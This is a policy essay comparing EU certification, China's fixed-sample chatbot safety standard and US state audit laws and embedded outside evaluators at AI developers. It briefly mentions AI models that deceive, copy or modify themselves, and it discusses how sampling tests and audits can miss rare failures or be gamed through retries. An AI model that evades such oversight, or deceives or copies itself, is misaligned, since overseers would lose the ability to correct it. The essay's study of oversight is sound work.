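Both systems can apply to one product. If the recruitment company built its tool on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would have to evaluate Astra for dangers such as cyberattacks, and the recruitment company would have to assess how the tool ranked nurses. Neither assessment could replace the other. A virologist who tested Astra for a month would not learn how it treats nurses with career breaks, and a small model with no dangerous abilities could still rank those nurses unfairly.

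The EU needs tiers based on both ability and use. Tiers based on ability alone can leave out a weak model in a sensitive job, and those based on use alone can leave out a powerful general model that nobody has assigned to a particular job. But the EU applies its strongest form of outside control, the certificate, only to the tier based on use.

### Are there enough notified bodies?

Critics can fairly object that providers will assess their own systems in seven of the eight Annex III areas. These areas cover decisions about jobs, loans, asylum and policing, where a faulty system could harm thousands of people. Under the principle behind IEC 61508, harm on that scale would call for a more independent assessor.

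The Act limited outside assessment at first partly because professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with AI. The 2026 amendments also note delays in setting up national assessment systems. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, they let bodies that already certify regulated products assess high-risk AI in those products, under certain conditions. They also simplify applications for permanent status. But the 18 months will end in January 2028, about six months before the product rules start, so the bodies will need permanent status by then to handle the main rush of assessments.

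Medical devices show what a shortage of assessors can look like. *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a software vendor's press release, cites a Commission survey in which 71% of notified bodies said a certificate took more than 13 months. It also gives an estimate of more than 15,000 applications waiting at 51 bodies, or about 294 each. If each application took six to ten weeks of a reviewer's time, as the vendor suggests, the average body would need roughly 40 to 65 reviewers working for a year to clear its backlog. The vendor sells software to these bodies, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. It also blames most of the delay on waiting for manufacturers to answer questions, which hiring more assessors would not fix.

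The shortage of assessors is a good reason not to require a certificate for every recruitment tool in December 2027. But it is no reason to keep self-assessment as the rule once more assessors are available, or to forgo independent tests of a sample of the tools until then. National authorities can inspect systems after they go on sale, and providers risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (for large companies, whichever is higher). But rejected applicants may never learn that a tool made a mistake, so complaints are an unreliable way to find the worst systems.

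Article 43 already lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to the other seven areas after considering how well self-assessment works and how many assessors are available. The Commission could begin by requiring outside tests of the tools that affect the most people and let providers keep assessing the rest. To judge whether self-assessment works, it would first need independent results to compare with the providers' own.

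## China: a fixed manual sample before a service opens

In China, a company has to assess a chatbot before opening it to the public. The national standard requires people to read at least 1,600 answers and software to check at least 1,000. In the main test, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of 31 listed risks. The EU's Code of Practice leaves the size of each test to the company. China's fixed minimums make the test inexpensive and easy to repeat, but a sample of this size reveals little about rare, severe failures.

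### Which services have to file

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to file if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers file through local offices of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). As the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), Chinese regulators have required similar filings and assessments for recommendation algorithms since March 2022.

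The tier therefore depends on a service's possible influence on the public, not on the model's abilities. The standard would cover a mediocre public chatbot but not a model that was very good at finding software flaws, as long as only its developer's staff used that model.

A company that builds an app on a model that has already been through the national process registers the app locally instead. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed national filing and 435 apps had registered by the end of 2025. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) reports 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by the end of October 2026. National filings therefore grew by about 50 a month. If each needed the 20 business days that SecureBio's standard recommends, about 50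 expert teams would have to work year-round.

### From 31 risks to a pass mark

The current standard is GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and succeeded *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the 2024 document as a clear standard for the security assessment in the Interim Measures.

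The company first writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The bank has to cover all 31 risks and every language and format the service offers, such as text and images.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, spreading harmful falsehoods | 50 |
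| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, leaking trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless medical information | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870. It should update the bank at least once a month. The assessment of the chatbot's answers then has four parts:

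- People judge the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank. At least 90% must be free of all 31 risks.
- Software judges the answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions, with the same pass mark. It can use a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which the company updates weekly, and classifiers, which are models that sort text or images into categories.
- People check at least 300 questions from a separate bank of 500 that the chatbot should refuse. It must refuse at least 95%, so it may answer no more than 15 of the 300.
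- People check at least 300 questions from another bank of 500 that the chatbot should answer. It may refuse no more than 5%, or 15 of the 300.

Keyword checks are fast, but they can flag a history answer that quotes a banned slogan and miss a harmful answer that contains no listed word. Classifiers can consider more of the wording but also make mistakes, which is a good reason to have people judge their own sample. The 2024 document required separate samples for keywords and classifiers, whereas the 2025 standard combines them.

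The test for excessive refusals is needed because a chatbot that refused everything would produce no prohibited content. The questions a chatbot should answer include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by having its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any further processing. If the company puts a filter between the model and the user, some of the bad answers in the sample would never reach the public. The assessment also covers the company's records, complaint procedures and training data. People check at least 4,000 training items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

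The 90% pass mark is one of the standard's main requirements, but the sample sizes, the question banks and the refusal marks are in an appendix of reference methods. In the 2024 document, the sample sizes and all the pass marks were requirements.

### Who does the assessment, and when to repeat it

Under the 2024 document, a company could do the assessment itself or commission a third party, and it submitted the report with its filing. An in-house report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment, and the person responsible for checking its legality. The legal representative could sign in two of these roles.

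The 2025 standard does not repeat the rule on signatures. The company still organises its own assessments, and the standard lists third-party evaluators among its intended users. It does not require the people judging the answers to be independent of the development team or to have any knowledge of medicine, weapons or cybersecurity. A chatbot that gives medical information needs safeguards suited to that use, but it could pass without a clinician reading any of its answers.

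A company must repeat the assessment after an "important" update. The standard doesn't define "important" or set a fixed interval, so the company has to judge how much a model has changed, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. The standard also suggests regression tests after updates, using questions known to cause trouble. It requires regular monitoring and monthly updates to the question bank, but does not require companies to rerun the questions monthly. A company could add questions about a new danger every month without checking how its current chatbot answers them.

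### What 100 failures in 1,000 can show

With a sample of 1,000 and a pass mark of 90%, a chatbot can give up to 100 bad answers and still pass. If it gives exactly 100, a 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from about 8% to 12%. The interval assumes the questions are a random sample of all similar questions the company could have written.

Chance matters most for chatbots close to the pass mark:

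| True failure rate | Chance of passing the manual sample |
| --- | --- |
| 8% | 99% |
| 9% | 88% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |

The test therefore distinguishes quite well between a chatbot that fails 8% of the time and one that fails 12%. But the standard sets no limit on the number of attempts. If a company drew new questions each time, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 11% would have about an even chance of passing the manual sample at least once in four tries.

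Errors by the reviewers can matter more than chance. If they overlooked one bad answer in five, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 12% would appear to fail 9.6% of the time, and its chance of passing would rise from 3% to almost 70%. The standard calls for companies to write down how to recognise each risk, which should help. But it doesn't require a second person to check the reviewers' judgements, as it does for the labelled examples companies use to train a model to be safer.

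The refusal tests are less precise because their samples are smaller. If a chatbot answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, the confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 3% to 8%.

These figures don't measure how often ordinary users will get a bad answer. The failure rate in everyday use could be far below 10%, because the company writes its questions to cover the 31 risks, while most users ask about homework, recipes and work.

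### Rare failures and determined attackers

If a chatbot gave dangerous instructions in response to one in 10,000 questions of the kind in the bank, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including such a question. The company would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If users asked a million such questions a day, the chatbot would give dangerous instructions about 100 times a day. A sample of 1,000 with no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.3%.

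If the sample included the dangerous answer, it would count as one of the 100 permitted failures, the same as a mild stereotype about an occupation. A reviewer might well flag it as dangerous, but the pass mark would not require that.

The pass mark also applies to the whole sample, not to each risk. The seven risks to people's rights need only 20 questions each, or 140 in a bank of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 70 of them. A chatbot could fail all of these, including those about endangering health and invading privacy, and still pass if it did well on the rest. The refusal tests might not reveal this either, because their questions only have to cover discrimination and "socialist core values". A separate pass mark for each risk would solve the problem, although some risks would need more questions for a meaningful result.

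Expert red-teamers would follow up a partial answer instead of moving on to another random question. The standard doesn't require follow-up questions, so a company could meet it without finding a fault like the one in the ibuprofen example. A criminal needs only one approach that works, and can reuse it. The average failure rate on 1,000 unrelated questions is almost no help in estimating how long he would need to find that approach.

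### Why a fixed sample is still useful

Checking a chatbot's 1,600 answers would take about 27 hours at a minute per answer. SecureBio's biologists spent almost as long with GPT-5.5, but Chinese companies can use staff without doctorates for most of their questions. Checking 4,000 items of training text at the same rate would take another 67 hours. Writing the three question banks also takes time, but a company can reuse most of the questions for its next version.

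A fixed sample also lets a company compare versions. If the old version gave 60 bad answers to a set of 1,000 questions and the new one gave 90 to the same set, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the increase. The company would have a specific reason to investigate before launch, and could read the 90 bad answers to find the cause. By contrast, OpenAI's employees had only a feeling that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was slightly off.

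The clear pass mark leaves managers less room for argument than a criterion such as whether a model is "significantly more capable" than its predecessor, because 880 good answers fall short when the standard requires 900.

Scores are harder to compare between companies than between versions of one company's chatbot, because each company writes its own questions. A company that scores 97% may have a safer chatbot or easier questions. The standard is also intended as a reference for regulators, who could get comparable scores by giving every company the same questions. They would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, or companies could train their models on the answers.

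It is also uncertain how carefully companies follow the standard. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, questions how far they will heed such guidelines in the rush to release new models. Regulators do enforce the duty to file, and a national campaign in 2025 targeted models that had skipped it, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a law-firm review of that year's developments. But regulators can catch a company that never filed much more easily than they can check whether another company's reviewers read 1,600 answers.

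### Prohibited content and severe risks

CSET sees the Chinese standards mainly as a response to the leadership's concern that AI could produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The question bank fits that reading, since it must have at least 50 questions for each risk in the political and discrimination groups but only 20 for endangering someone's health. None of the 31 risks specifically concerns cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some questions about them would fit under terrorism, national security or illegal content, but a company could fill those categories without including any.

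The 2024 document told companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for these dangers, and the 2025 standard leaves the passage out.

In August 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments published draft AI ethics rules that would require a second review by experts, after an initial ethics review, for listed activities. According to Mondaq, the list covers research and development on systems that merge humans with machines, systems that steer public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems. The experts would review the ethics of a project rather than red-team a finished model.

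Severity matters more once a service is open. TC260's emergency guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents into four levels by whom they affect, the loss to the business and the harm to society. A company must immediately report a serious violation of socialist core values or a large data leak if such incidents happen five times within 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or could harm society. A single answer that would have counted as one permitted failure in the pre-launch test can therefore trigger an emergency report after launch.

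## United States: yearly audits and voluntary outside evaluators

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer complies with it, whereas China's standard sets how many answers a company should check. California has passed laws on who may work as an AI auditor but doesn't require developers to hire one. Six companies have promised the White House that they will work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

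### What a yearly audit can and can't catch

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that biologists will test any model that scores above a certain level on an automated biology test. An auditor would ask for the score, the biologists' report, the date they finished and the name of the person who approved the release. If the model came out a week before the biologists finished, the auditor could discover this from the records, without testing the model. An outside evaluator who received only the model would probably never find out.

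But an auditor can only check compliance with rules that exist. OpenAI had no rule that employees' unease could block a launch, so an auditor might have found no breach in its release of the flattering GPT-4o update. Breaches of vague rules are also hard to prove. An auditor could easily tell whether Anthropic had tested a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute, as it once promised. It would be much harder to show that Anthropic was wrong in deciding a model was not "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. Yearly audits could therefore encourage developers to make vaguer promises, unless auditors also judge whether the promises are good enough.

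A yearly audit also comes too late for most releases. At the rate OpenAI released leading models in 2026, one audit would cover about seven models, most of them already replaced. The auditor might find a bad practice in time to prevent the next mistake, but users would already have had the faulty model for months.

### The new rules in Illinois and California

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had transparency and safety laws for large developers, but Illinois went further by requiring a yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

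The law's main duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, according to Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026). The tier therefore depends partly on revenue, so a start-up with $400 million could build a model as good at cyberattacks as GPT-6 Astra and not need an audit.

A large developer must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and its internal use of frontier models, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It must also publish a transparency report before each deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model, whereas the auditor reports once a year.

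Developers must also send the state emergency agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027 and its audit requirement begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Hoodline instead gives January 2027 as the start date for audits.

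California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. Applicants must show that they are competent and describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

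SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire one of these organisations, but it gives them a reason to. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the developer had an audit under a recognised standard, although the audit does not settle the case.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. According to NPR, the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. Under that wording, a company could choose an auditor that never tests a model.

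| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Auditors | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia |
| Who may audit | An independent third party | Any auditor that meets the state's criteria can seek recognition | An independent external auditor or evaluator |
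| How often | Every year | No required audits, but recognised organisations report to the state every year | No interval reported |
| What becomes public | A redacted audit report, with copies to the emergency agency and the attorney general | The state's criteria for recognition | No publication rule reported |
| What follows a failure | Penalties, with a separate penalty for repeat violations | The state can suspend or end an auditor's recognition | No legal penalty |

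California has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, the same day the audit duty starts in Illinois. The two laws could complement each other, because a developer in Illinois could look for an auditor that California has already vetted. But if California waits until the deadline, developers will have to choose their first auditors without that help.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit could range from reading a few documents to searching a company's systems for evidence that its managers are lying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers would know how much confidence to place in an audit.

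| Level | What the auditor examines | How far the auditor relies on the company | When it might be possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Heavily | Now. The best audits of early 2026 reached this level |
| AAL-2 | More of the company's risks as a whole | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information | Soon, for the most advanced developers |
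| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Much less | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, closely enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Least | Not yet feasible |

Auditors should get more access at higher levels. Depending on the audit, this could include the model's internal workings, training records, decisions about computing power and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues want these audits to compare the company's practices with regulations and industry best practice, as well as with its own rules.

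They also propose a better schedule than one audit a year. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour. A major release or serious incident would lead to an extra review. Each finding would state its assumptions and expire when one of them stopped being true. If an auditor approved a model's biology safeguards in March and the developer replaced the filters in April, readers would know the March finding no longer applied.

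Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could benefit if audits became common. That doesn't make the levels less useful, but people with no stake in auditing should also help decide which level a law requires.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access similar to its employees'. NPR describes this as the first such arrangement in the field. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would evaluate models, attack them and assess whether they behaved as intended.

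METR started with similar access a month later. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

Reuters describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing for its evaluators:

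- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of their reports, but they can object in public.
- The third tier, which METR has, combines employee-like access with similar rights to publish.

SecureBio is in the first tier, so it has the weakest right to publish, even though its specialists would be the hardest to replace. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic may expand SecureBio's access afterwards. Accenture's position is less clear. Accenture was promised employee-like access in the September announcement, but by mid-October Anthropic described all its partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access.

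Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for putting evaluators inside a company. Apollo says that a model can do harm during internal use, and that an evaluator can't judge the company's monitoring or its response to warnings from the model alone. It also argues that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself when it published the paper, but the break-in is a good example of what testing only the final checkpoint can miss.

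### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

Apollo will examine only the models, time periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). It can talk only to employees OpenAI has selected and authorised, and OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons. However, OpenAI agreed not to hide evidence just because it is unfavourable.

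thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He quotes a further restriction: if Apollo learns something from an employee, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The other three evaluators have different jobs. METR can choose what to investigate when it looks for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs, which is closer to technical support than to an audit. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's alignment tests are adequate, and in 2027 it plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That study could show how much a bad result affects the decision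 to launch, which system cards usually don't explain.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord. As NPR describes it, the accord sets no minimum level of access, so OpenAI could plausibly meet those commitments while falling short of Altman's promise.

### Accenture's business with the companies it might judge

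Accenture had a large business relationship with Anthropic before becoming an evaluator. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other firms adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it, according to Anthropic (2025). They also agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture that would design new products. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier.

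If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, their colleagues would have a harder time selling it. The evaluators may be honest, and Accenture may be large enough not to depend on one customer. But NPR found that the press releases about the evaluation work did not mention the possible conflict. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among its criteria for evaluators and said they should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

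California's criteria would not automatically exclude Accenture. SB 813 lets an auditor charge a reasonable market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor has to manage its conflicts of interest and remain free from the company's control. The state agency would have to decide whether an auditor that also sells the company's product can meet those conditions.

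Charities have a milder version of the problem. METR relies on donations, but AI companies give it free computing power and access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR would lose both if the companies stopped inviting it to evaluate their models.

### What METR found and what Anthropic redacted

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports suggest that an evaluator can depend on a company's goodwill and still disagree with it. The February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*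 (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had published the reports on time would have missed both findings.

From mid-August to late October, METR also examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, and thought that AI was responsible for much, but not all, of the increase. This comes close to Anthropic's threshold, which is that automation alone doubles the pace of progress.

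Readers can't check this reasoning themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could list important evidence that it was not able to discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

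In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster and increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator with secure systems and qualified staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing full audit reports with company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

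### Whether outside review should be compulsory

A legal duty to undergo audits would give outside reviewers more bargaining power. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that dislikes a reviewer's terms can skip the review. From 2028, large developers in Illinois will need an audit every year, so an auditor who refuses bad terms can at least cause them some difficulty.

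The developer may still be able to find a more lenient auditor. California's ban on fees that depend on the result would not prevent this, because an auditor can hope to be hired again next year even if this year's contract doesn't mention it. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms, waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, and a body with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for new ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

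The shortage of auditors is a more serious objection. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI company because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His company is in the security business, but METR's experience partly supports him. At 11 weeks per assessment, a team could finish four or five a year, while Anthropic has released three models in twelve weeks. Europe's shortage of notified bodies shows that a legal duty can create a queue when qualified assessors are scarce.

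The Illinois revenue threshold reduces the demand for auditors, since only a few companies both build frontier models and earn enough to meet it. But a shortage of auditors could still lead them to check paperwork without testing the models. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

Auditors could reduce this danger without testing every release. If a developer launched seven leading models in a year, the auditor could choose two at random and have specialists repeat the most important tests on the saved checkpoints. Each model would have only a 29% chance of being chosen, but the developer would not know in advance which two to prepare, so it would have to keep good records and a working copy of all seven.
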